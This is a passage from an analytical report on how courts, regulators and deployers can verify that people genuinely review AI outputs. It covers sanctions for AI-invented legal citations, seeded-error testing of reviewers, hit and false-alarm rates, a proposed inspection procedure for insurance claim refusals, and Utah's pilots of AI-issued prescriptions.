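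The lawyers offered to warn their colleagues in an article in the state bar journal. In it, DeVore wrote that he had certified that he did not use AI to write the brief. He had not used AI to write it, but the judge pointed out that this was not what he had certified. DeVore was still misdescribing his own signed statement after a court hearing about it. The judge found that the article played down the errors, but accepted it as a good-faith apology and imposed no sanctions.

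In August 2026 the same court warned but did not fine a lawyer who had not filed the certificate, according to Berman (2026), in *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient*. She had relied on software to check her citations and could not explain how invented quotations had got into her filings.

In Starr's court in northern Texas, *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024) requires lawyers who used generative AI for a brief to disclose it on the first page. A lawyer who omits the disclosure certifies that he did not use it. In *Wilson v. KIPP Texas, Inc* (2025), a lawyer had used ChatGPT to compare two job descriptions, and his client's sworn declaration quoted 11 statements that appeared in neither. The court found that he had falsely certified that he had not used AI. He had to pay the other side's costs for one brief and take two hours of training.

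A lawyer may not realise that his silence counts as certification, so the rule probably does little to make him check, though it makes false statements easier to punish. Ontario's rule is better in this respect. Since 2024, it has required lawyers to sign a statement that the authorities in a written argument are authentic, as the law firm Cassels explains. The court can see at once if the statement is missing. Law360 Canada's *Continued misuse of generative AI in Canadian courts* describes a 2026 case in which the judge found that the lawyer had deliberately left it out. Perhaps the lawyer was unwilling to sign a false statement, even though he was willing to file unchecked text.

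### Certificates in 2026

Courts still disagree about whether to require certificates. By late 2025, a tracker run by the law firm Ropes & Gray had 190 entries for requirements to disclose or verify AI use and five for bans on it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Standing Order* (2025) requires lawyers who used AI to certify under penalty of perjury that they "independently reviewed" the document. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an order by one judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, directs lawyers only to obey Rule 11 and the other existing rules.

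In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court (2026) barred the state's lower courts from requiring their own AI disclosures and certificates. Instead, anyone who signs a filing now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", whether or not AI was involved. The court may punish a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

This is easier to enforce than a certificate of human review, because an opposing lawyer can look up a case and find that it does not exist without knowing who checked the brief or how. But it works because a citation is either real or invented. The insurer's employee could similarly guarantee that she had quoted the surgeon's notes correctly, but not that six weeks of physiotherapy was unnecessary, because two careful doctors might disagree about that.

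### More than 2,000 cases

According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases worldwide on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. People without a lawyer account for 885 of the American cases, and lawyers were involved in 587.

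| Year | US cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

Most of these lawyers did not lose much money. Vaquill AI found a payment of more than $1 in 158 of the 587 cases. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, though these amounts can include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. Vaquill AI also found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases.

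Some courts have become harsher. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from a case over five citations that ChatGPT had invented. The judge complained that reprimands and modest fines were not deterring people, according to the Daily Journal's *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track*. The judge wrote in the ruling, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Johnson v. Dunn*, that a sanction must make this misuse of AI "unprofitable". LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Sixth Circuit fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations, though the court did not expressly find that AI had produced them.

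### Do the penalties deter?

In 2023, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison suspected that the publicity around *Mata* would deter lawyers from making the same mistake. By May 2025 he was calling this naive (Willison 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*). One lawyer repeated the mistake after being sanctioned himself. According to Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*, a court fined him and his firm $3,000 in 2025 and another $5,000 in 2026 for what it called "this exact type of error".

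These cases prove that the threat of punishment does not stop every lawyer, but they do not prove that it fails in general, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents lawyers file. American cases involving lawyers rose about 26-fold between 2024 and the first nine months or so of 2026. If lawyers filed ten times as many AI-assisted documents in the later period, known cases per document would have risen about 2.6-fold. If they filed 50 times as many, known cases per document would have fallen by nearly half.

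Detection has probably changed too, since judges and opposing lawyers now look for invented citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) also points out that the known cases are only those in which somebody got caught and a court reported it.

The count also cannot show whether certificates help, because judges may have introduced them in courts that already had more problems. A better study would check every citation in random samples of briefs from courts with and without certificates, filed before and after the rules began.

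A rough calculation shows why a typical fine may be too small. Skipping a check pays, in money alone, if

saving > chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty

Suppose a lawyer saves three hours, worth $900, by not checking a brief. If the penalty is $3,000, skipping the check pays unless the chance of being caught and fined is above 30%. If getting caught costs $50,000 in total, because clients leave or a disciplinary body steps in, skipping the check loses money on average even when the chance is only 2%.

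By the same calculation, an employer that saves $50 by not having a manager properly review an AI decision to dismiss someone would come out ahead under SB 947 unless the authorities caught and fined it more than one time in ten, because the fine is at most $500. They may well catch fewer, because a fired worker can't check whether the review happened the way a lawyer can look up a citation. In court, each side's lawyer has a strong motive to find mistakes in the other's brief, and an invented case is easy to prove. If false certificates appear even there, they are likely to be more common where nobody can check them.

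### What personal liability can achieve

Making one person liable for the whole document has an advantage over a vague claim that "a person" reviewed it, because it removes the excuse that somebody else was checking. Both Stephan and GMAC's outside lawyers could have used that excuse. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the federal court in eastern North Carolina said that a lawyer is responsible for the authorities in his brief "regardless of how they came to appear" there.

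Liability also gives the signer a reason to refuse. An employee who could lose her licence over a false signature can tell her manager that she needs another hour with the file. This may be partly why foreclosures fell in New York once lenders' lawyers had to vouch for the papers. The lawyers had professional licences to protect, and they had some power to refuse because they could turn down a client.

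But liability works by changing what people are willing to sign, so it does little about mistakes they do not know they are making. An Arizona lawyer had set up a four-step review that ended with her own check before filing, yet a brief with three invented cases got through. The court found that "failures occurred at every level", according to PPC Land's *Arizona court sanctions lawyer for AI-generated false citations*. A heavier penalty would not alert an employee affected by automation bias to an error she had not noticed. It might make her slow down and look again, but that helps only if she has the time.

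### Elish's moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish made the best-known objection to holding the nearest person responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for its failures, even though the operator had little control over what it did. The operator then protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

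One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel showed only whether the system had sent the command to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the control room's design had helped cause their mistake.

The insurer's employee could easily be in this position. The insurer decides how many claims she handles, which documents she sees and how much extra work it takes to disagree with the AI system. If she has to sign for each refusal at her own risk, the insurer can fire her when a bad one comes to light and change nothing else. Hopkins notes that if an AI tool saves ten minutes of drafting but a colleague spends fifteen minutes checking the result, the work has only moved to the colleague. A personal penalty would also move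 the risk to the insurer's employee.

Oregon's June 2026 guidance for state employees has reviewers accept the blame in advance: "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that." For a low-risk internal task, Oregon asks the reviewer only to scan the output and verify the facts that would cause harm if wrong. It says signing off a document or closing a ticket is often enough to document the review. This is reasonable for a meeting summary that the reviewer can correct herself. It would be a poor model for reviewing decisions to refuse medical treatment, because an employee can be willing to take the blame without having had time to read the file or authority to change the result.

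Elish's objection applies less to lawyers, who can usually decline to sign, but even their control over what they sign varies. Out-of-state lawyers often need a local lawyer to sign their filings with them. In one case, the court found that the local lawyers had acted as a "rubberstamp". It removed them from the case, referred them to the bar authorities and fined them $1,000 each, while the two lawyers who had drafted the filings were fined $2,500 and $3,500, according to Reason's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides*. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in Delaware sanctioned two lawyers but not the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

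Matching the penalty to what the person controls would answer much of Elish's objection. The insurer's employee should be responsible for what she says she did herself. If she swears she read the surgeon's notes and the log shows she never opened them, she has lied, and it is fair to punish her. The insurer should be responsible for the refusal itself and for any caseload that made an honest signature impossible.

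## Testing whether reviewers catch mistakes

Certificates, logs and sworn statements are evidence about a particular review. An insurer could instead test whether its employee catches the AI system's mistakes. A good score would not prove that she read the physiotherapy claim, but she could not get one by approving everything unread.

### Why the override rate misleads

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, so their override rate was about 5%. That rate alone doesn't show whether the officers deferred to the system or agreed with it for good reasons.

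Suppose an AI system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. One reviewer reads every file and rejects those 50, while another rejects 50 at random without reading any. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the second reviewer will catch only two or three of the mistakes and overturn about 47 correct decisions.

Two other measures tell these reviewers apart:

hit rate = wrong outputs the reviewer rejects ÷ all wrong outputs

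false-alarm rate = correct outputs the reviewer rejects ÷ all correct outputs

| | Reads every file | Rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Hit rate | 100% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions left after review | 0 | about 95 |

Without any review, 50 decisions would have been wrong, so the random reviewer nearly doubles the number. A regulator that set a minimum override rate would encourage this, because rejecting a few claims at random is the quickest way to meet it.

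Both measures are necessary, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. To calculate them, somebody has to know which outputs were wrong. Experts could re-examine a random sample, but if the insurer's system is right about 97 claims in every 100, they would have to go through nearly 700 claims to find 20 mistakes. It takes much less work to use seeded errors, which are cases with known mistakes that a tester places among the real ones.

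### Fake guns at the airport

Airports have used this method for years. Real bombs and guns are so rare in hand luggage that ordinary work reveals little about whether a screener would notice one. With threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports the weapon, the software displays a message that it was fictional.

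Many countries require threat image projection, which adds images of weapons and other threats to X-rays of passengers' bags, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the projected weapons. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to take remedial training and pass an image test before they return to work. The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests using the technique to keep people who oversee AI systems alert.

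Such a programme went wrong in the United States. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report from the US Congress's audit agency, found that in the 2013 fiscal year nearly 14% of airports sent no projection results to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints. The TSA said the software did not work with some new X-ray machines, so the tests had been off for long periods. It had no process for checking whether every airport had reported.

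The TSA also runs covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a prohibited item through a checkpoint. Local TSA staff usually organised them. When the agency hired a contractor to run the same tests at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than in the local tests. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and staff at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted had trouble finding testers whom screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap between the two sets of results narrowed after headquarters began discussing the contractor's findings with local managers.

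An insurer that tested its own reviewers would have the same problem and a commercial reason to make the test easy. An outside body should therefore choose the seeded errors and keep the scores.

Even an honest test may not predict performance against real threats. While the TSA was using projected images, auditors from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general ran covert tests. The detailed results are secret, but DHS OIG (2015) called them "disappointing and troubling". The tests also covered equipment and procedures, so they don't prove that screeners missed weapons on the X-ray. However, according to a later GAO report, the inspector general found deficiencies in the screeners' own performance in 2017.

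### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that people become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. It found no consistent change in their ability to tell targets from other objects.

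This is a problem for anyone overseeing an accurate AI system. If the insurer's system improves from 10 mistakes per 100 claims to one, the employee reviewing its decisions will probably miss a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

Seeding can help by making mistakes more common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 102 students searched displays of L shapes for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of the displays. Half of the students also saw 50 extra displays scattered among the others, each containing a T, and were shown afterwards where it was. The other half got a single block of extra displays. Both groups found more of the real Ts than they did without the extra displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

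But when the students had to look for both a T and an O, the benefit depended on how often each letter had appeared in the extra displays. An insurer that seeded only wrong dates might therefore train its employee to notice wrong dates but do little to help her notice a misread diagnosis.

Becker and colleagues also review remedies that did not work. Making people wait before they answered did not remove the effect of rarity, which is another argument against minimum review times. People found more targets overall when they were filmed, but rare targets were still harder to find than common ones.

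The evidence for seeding is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets also increased false alarms in an earlier experiment. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen for cancer.

If seeding does make people more alert, an employee who scores well in March, when the tester is seeding errors, may do worse in April, when nobody is. The tester should therefore seed a few errors all year round.

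### A test with 20 seeded errors

Suppose a tester places 20 errors among the 2,000 claims that the insurer's employee reviews in a month. She passes if she catches at least 14. If she has the same chance *h* of catching each error, her chance of catching exactly *k* of them is

C(20, *k*) × *h*^*k* × (1 − *h*)^(20 − *k*)

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* errors out of 20. Adding up the results for every *k* from 14 to 20 gives her chance of passing.

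| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 70% | 61% |
| 80% | 91% |
| 90% | more than 99% |

The test distinguishes well between a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and one who catches half. It is much less reliable near the pass mark, where a reviewer who catches 70% will fail about four times in ten. Seeding more errors would help. With 100 errors and a pass mark of 70, a reviewer who catches 80% would pass more than 99% of the time, and one who catches half would almost never pass.

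The insurer could undermine these figures by choosing which results to publish. A reviewer who catches half the errors and takes the 20-error test every month has about an even chance of passing at least once in a year. The tester should report every result and set a maximum false-alarm rate.

The pass mark also means little unless the errors are realistically difficult. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, and in each of these Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

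People may miss different mistakes than AI systems do, but omissions are probably hard for them to spot too, because nothing on the page looks wrong. A tester who planted only false numbers could easily overestimate how well the insurer's employee catches mistakes. Some of the 20 errors should therefore be omissions, such as a summary that leaves out the surgeon's remark that the customer still can't climb stairs.

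### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory AI system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany in 2023.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and then decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had solved more sums or returned more money.

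About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told them that relying on this system might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, because the professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. Those who worked without AI tended to favour women. Those who used the fair system showed no such preference, and those who used the discriminatory system discriminated against women.

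But the professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Their own preferences explained some of the overrides. When asked beforehand, Italians and Germans each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

These professionals still made discriminatory decisions, although they would have seemed far more independent than the Spanish police officers to an inspector who looked only at override rates. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

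The experiment was artificial, since a bank does not normally choose borrowers in pairs on the basis of six characteristics. This is a common weakness. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. In follow-up interviews, participants described putting their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, a pressure that the experiment had not created.

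The study also shows how ordinary seeded tests can miss discrimination. Choosing one man over one woman is not necessarily a mistake, so discrimination may be visible only across many decisions. A tester could check for it by seeding pairs of files that are identical except for the applicant's gender or nationality and comparing the outcomes.

### Judging the claim before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to hide the AI system's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own decision. Colorado's draft rules would count such a record as evidence that the recommendation did not influence the decision. The EDPS says the delay can reduce automation bias and notes that some radiologists already work this way.

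*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes software for evaluating documents such as grant proposals. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before seeing the AI's, and the software then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences. The paper demonstrates the software on a simulated peer review but does not test whether it improves decisions.

The experimental evidence is limited. In *Who Goes First?*, a 2022 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with help from an AI tool. Those who first had to record a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Recording an answer first may therefore lead a reviewer to reject good advice as well as bad.

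*EduPanel* (2026) found that experts who had already rated teaching videos seldom changed their ratings after checking an AI system's. Some of the AI's ratings contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, but they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. They changed only roughly 11 of the 312 ratings in the planted-error cases in the wrong direction. The study didn't compare them with experts who saw the AI's rating first, so the order may not explain these results.

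This method appeals to the insurer mainly because it makes agreement informative. Suppose the system recommends refusing 30 of 100 claims. If the employee sees the recommendations first, she can agree with all 100 without opening a file. If she has to decide first and refuses 30 at random, she will agree with the system on about 58. If she agrees on 90, she is almost certainly not guessing.

This works only if the employee cannot predict the recommendation. If the insurer sends her only proposed refusals, she can write "refuse" every time and match the system perfectly, so the insurer would have to include claims that the system recommends paying. The employee would also have to judge every claim from scratch, which would use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. The insurer could reduce this work by hiding the recommendation for only a random sample of claims.

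### Recognising the test cases

Reviewers may learn to recognise seeded errors, and their hit rate would then overstate how many real mistakes they catch. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 projected images. After adjusting for the sampling, they found that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon appeared to pass through another object in the bag. Others showed a weapon where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

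An insurer's test cases could have similar flaws. The employee might notice that the patient has an unusual customer number or that the surgeon retired last year. Colleagues could also warn each other, especially if the software reveals each seeded error as soon as someone handles it.

A tester can look for this problem by comparing seeded errors with the system's own. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes such a comparison for software that AI both writes and checks:

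ratio = miss rate on the system's own errors ÷ miss rate on seeded errors

Suppose the employee misses 20% of the seeded errors, but experts re-examine a sample of her claims and find that she missed 60% of the system's own errors, a ratio of 3. Ghanem would take a ratio above 1 as a sign that the checker tends to fail in the same places as the system, and warns that people lose their independence if they read the machine's verdict before forming a view. A high ratio could also mean that the employee recognises the seeded cases. Either way, her test score would overstate how well she catches the system's errors.

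The most realistic test cases are probably mistakes that the system has already made. The insurer could take old claims that it wrongly refused and later paid on appeal, change the names and dates, and put them back in the queue. These cases would not fully represent the system's mistakes, because few customers appeal and the worst mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

Seeding a live queue can also harm real people. If a tester changes a correct recommendation on a current claim and the employee misses the change, a customer could lose six weeks of physiotherapy. Testers can avoid this by using closed claims, provided the software stops any letter or payment from going out. Real customers would still wait slightly longer, but 20 test cases among 2,000 claims would add only about 1% to the employee's work.

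### When review makes decisions worse

A reviewer with a high hit rate can still do more harm than good. If *e* is the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *h* the reviewer's hit rate and *f* her false-alarm rate, then

share wrong after review = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the insurer's system recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 30 are wrong. The employee catches 80% of the wrong refusals but also overturns 5% of the correct ones. She leaves six wrong refusals in place and adds about 49 wrong approvals, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 30 to about 55. To reduce the total, she would have to overturn fewer than about 2.5% of the correct refusals.

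Reviewers have to be more accurate to reduce errors when the AI itself is more accurate. With the 44% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate in *EduPanel*, reviewers who overturned every output they disagreed with would reduce errors only where the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time.

However, this calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. In the example, 24 customers get treatment that the system had wrongly refused, while about 49 others get physiotherapy they don't need. Many people would accept the insurer's loss on those 49 to prevent the 24 wrongful refusals. Lawmakers should decide how to weigh the two kinds of mistake before anyone sets a pass mark, because an insurer would have a reason to worry more about false alarms.

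When a system is bad enough, even poor review can help. Crootof and colleagues describe MiDAS, which Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. It accused people automatically and, if they did not answer a questionnaire, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of its fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewers probably prevented some false accusations, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

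### Dignity and accountability

According to Crootof and colleagues, lawmakers may want a person involved for reasons other than catching errors, even if accuracy suffers. Some people believe that it is disrespectful to let a machine alone decide something important about a person, and that a human decision-maker protects that person's dignity. A reviewer can also give reasons that the customer can accept or contest, and can answer for the decision if it is wrong.

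A test of how many errors reviewers catch does not measure how respectfully they treat customers. One employee might catch 19 of 20 seeded errors but never speak to a customer. Another might catch only 12, but telephone a customer with an injured knee, ask how she manages the stairs at home and explain why she was refused. The customer may feel that the second employee treated her with more respect, even though the first is better at finding mistakes.

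The insurer would have to check these other purposes separately. An inspector could ask whether customers received reasons specific to their claims, and whether they could reach someone with the power to change the decision. The inspector would also need to check those reasons because, as Crootof and colleagues warn, a reviewer who does not understand why the system recommended refusal can only make up a justification afterwards.

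These purposes also limit the use of sampling. Re-examining a few hundred claims may be enough to estimate how often the insurer makes mistakes. But if the law requires review so that a person considers each customer's case, a customer whose claim nobody read has not received the review the law requires, even if the reviewers did well on their tests.

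## What a credible attestation of review would look like

None of the methods described so far could assure the insurer's customer that a person considered her claim, but together they would make a false statement of review much harder to get away with. The procedure below, devised for this report, combines them for the physiotherapy claim. No known law or standard requires it.

### Seven steps for one claim

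1. The employee logs in at the insurer's office, and software matches her face to a photograph on file. The record carries her staff number, and the regulator can find out her name.
2. The software shows her the surgeon's notes and the insurer's rules on physiotherapy, without an AI summary or a recommendation.
3. She records a provisional decision and the finding that counted most. Only then does the AI system's recommendation appear. She makes her final decision and explains any change of mind.
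4. Her signature covers the exact refusal letter, the recommendation and every document she had on screen. If someone changes any of them in a way that could affect the decision, her approval lapses.
5. Every evening the insurer sends the regulator the latest code from its log and the numbers of claims it paid and refused.
6. An outside inspector picks 2% of the claims at random and watches those reviews by video. The inspector also places old claims with known mistakes in the queue.
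7. The inspector signs a certificate limited to what the inspector saw and counted.

The queue has to include claims that the system would pay, so that the employee cannot predict its recommendation. She also must not know when the inspector is watching, so the inspector would speak to her only after she had clicked. The software would hold every letter until the evening, so that a delay would not reveal which claims had been chosen.

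The inspector could then ask her what the surgeon had requested and what in the notes would have led her to pay. The second question should be easy if she had looked for reasons to pay, but she might be able to improvise an answer even if she hadn't, so the inspector should compare her answer with the file.

The regulator should appoint the inspector and charge the insurer for the work, so the inspector does not depend on the insurer for next year's contract. If the inspector sees an employee refuse a claim without opening the notes, the insurer should have to reopen that employee's other recent refusals.

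A 2% sample catches more than it might seem to. If an employee skips the notes in a share *s* of her reviews and the inspector watches *n* of them, the chance of seeing her do it at least once is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

Suppose six employees share 10,000 claims a month, so the inspector watches about 33 reviews by each. If an employee skips the notes in one review out of ten, the inspector has a 97% chance of seeing it happen within a month. For an employee who skips them in one review out of 50, the chance is 49% in the first month but more than 99% over a year.

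### The certificate

The employee would sign a short statement about every claim she decides. For the physiotherapy claim, it might read:

> I read the surgeon's letter and pages 1 to 12 of the notes. At 10:30 I recorded a provisional decision to refuse, before I saw the system's recommendation. I gave the most weight to the finding that the knee now bends fully. I approved the attached letter at 10:34.

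She does not claim to have weighed the case properly, and an investigator could compare most of what she does claim with the log.

The inspector's certificate would cover a whole month:

> The regulator appointed me and pays my fee. In March the insurer reported 10,000 reviewed claims, which matches the number in its log. I chose 200 at random and watched each review live by video, without telling the reviewers which claims I had chosen. In 193 of the 200, the reviewer opened the medical evidence and recorded a provisional decision before the system's recommendation appeared. In the other seven, the reviewer did not open the evidence. I also placed 240 test claims in the queue. The system's recommendation was wrong in 120 of them, and reviewers rejected 93 of the wrong recommendations and 2 of the 120 correct ones. I did not watch the other 9,800 reviews. I do not certify that any refusal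 was right, or that any reviewer would have disagreed with the system if the facts had been different.

The customer should receive both the employee's statement and the certificate. There is a 98% chance that nobody watched the review of her claim, so she has only the employee's word for what happened in it. But the certificate shows that reviewers opened the evidence in 193 of the 200 reviews that were watched without their knowledge. This gives her some basis for deciding how far to trust the employee's statement, which the sentence in the insurer's original letter did not.

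### What the procedure would cost

At six minutes each, 10,000 claims take 1,000 hours a month. The table shows the extra work, assuming that the inspector questions each employee for five minutes and that each test claim takes 20 minutes to prepare.

| Extra work | Hours a month |
|---|---|
| A live witness for every claim | 1,000 |
| A live witness for 2% of claims | 20 |
| Questions after those reviews, counting both people's time | 33 |
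| Reviewing 240 test claims | 24 |
| Preparing the test claims | 80 |

A witness for every claim would double the cost. With a 2% sample, the watching, questions and tests take 157 hours, or just under a minute per claim. The test claims account for most of that time.

Six minutes may be far too little for the review itself. The 40-page physiotherapy file would take 50 minutes to read. If one claim in ten were that long, the reviews would take about 1,730 hours instead of 1,000, and the extra reading would cost several times as much as the inspector. An insurer that finds the procedure too expensive may therefore be unable to afford proper review, even without attestation.

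Small deployers have a better case for objecting to the cost. A company that makes 100 decisions a month would have two of them watched, which proves almost nothing. It would have to have an inspector watch a much larger share or wait more than a year to collect 33 observations.

### Utah's move from approval to sampling

In this procedure, a person reads every claim and the inspector samples the reviews. A deployer could save far more by having people read only a sample of the claims. Utah is testing this approach with medical prescriptions.

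In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the system chooses from a list of preapproved treatments. The stages below come from the company's own description, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

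| Stage | Patients | What doctors do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor checks every case after the system has issued the prescription |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor checks a sample, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a person |

The company described the final sample as 10% each month, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports weekly checks. The system can move up a stage only if it agrees with doctors 95% of the time, causes no serious adverse events, and has the state's written approval.

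Starting with full review and relaxing it as evidence builds is reasonable for acne creams, but the early stages include few patients. If 3% of patients had a serious adverse event, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none among the first 100.

Agreement is also easy to overstate. Doctronic, another company in Utah's programme, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Its own doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that the system recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When a doctor did not approve a renewal, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate. Doctronic's system would pass Nolla's 95% test only on the second figure.

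The second look could only raise the figure, because it applied only to disagreements. It would not have corrected a doctor who had wrongly approved a renewal. An inspector at the insurer should re-examine both agreements and disagreements.

Doctors' groups have objected to the goal as well as the figures. In a joint letter to the chair of Utah's medical licensing board, the ACP, an association of American internists, argued that agreement rates alone do not prove that an AI system can safely renew prescriptions by itself. It pointed out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. A doctor who checks only whether the system's answer was acceptable might also miss the decline, but a patient outside the sample has no doctor who could notice it. In April 2026, the licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, which was still running months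 later with doctors authorising every renewal.

The companies' own doctors do much of the checking. For example, Nolla's chief medical advisor is also one of the doctors overseeing its pilot. But Utah has begun an independent review of Doctronic's results, and its agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), lets state-vetted auditors receive patient data without names. Nolla also may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm, so if a prescription injures someone, the company cannot simply leave the blame with the doctor who reviewed it as part of a sample.

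Under the UK's draft guidance, spot checks do not count as review of the decisions left unchecked. A British version of Nolla's pilot would have to treat its prescriptions as solely automated from the second stage, even before spot checks began, because the doctor then looks at a decision only after it has taken effect. If the insurer moved to sampling, it could truthfully write, "Doctors check one in ten of our decisions", but it could not tell customers whose claims went unchecked that "a person reviewed your claim".

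### Surveillance and growing volume

The procedure puts employees under observation because their employer might lie, which seems unfair. The insurer might also use the recordings for other purposes, such as finding out who takes long breaks. An employee who spends 50 minutes on a long file could then look unproductive.

The inspector should keep the recordings, give the insurer only test results and evidence of false statements, and delete the rest after a fixed period. The inspector should also examine the managers by collecting their targets and bonus rules and interviewing employees in private.

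High volume is a harder problem. If the AI system handled 100,000 claims a month, the insurer would need about 57 full-time reviewers instead of six. The inspector could still watch 200 reviews, because the accuracy of a random sample depends mainly on its size. But three or four observations of each reviewer would show little about any of them. The insurer would be tempted to have a second AI system check the first.

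The mathematical model in Ghanem's paper on AI-written software shows why two checks can be weaker than they look:

share of undetected errors = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the system and its checker both do worse on the same cases. Suppose one claim in ten is hard. The system is wrong on 1% of the easy claims and 21% of the hard ones, or 3% overall. The checker misses 10% of the errors in easy claims and 60% in hard ones, which averages 15% over all claims. Multiplying the two averages gives an estimate of 45 undetected errors in 10,000 claims, but the actual number is 135, and 126 of them are in hard claims.

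People share blind spots too. Ghanem cites an experiment in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. But two AI models may have learned from much of the same data, and Ghanem cites evidence that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models improve. Rule-based software can independently check for the errors its rules cover, such as a wrong date or an expired policy, but it would not detect that the system had misread the surgeon's notes.

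### Ben Green's argument

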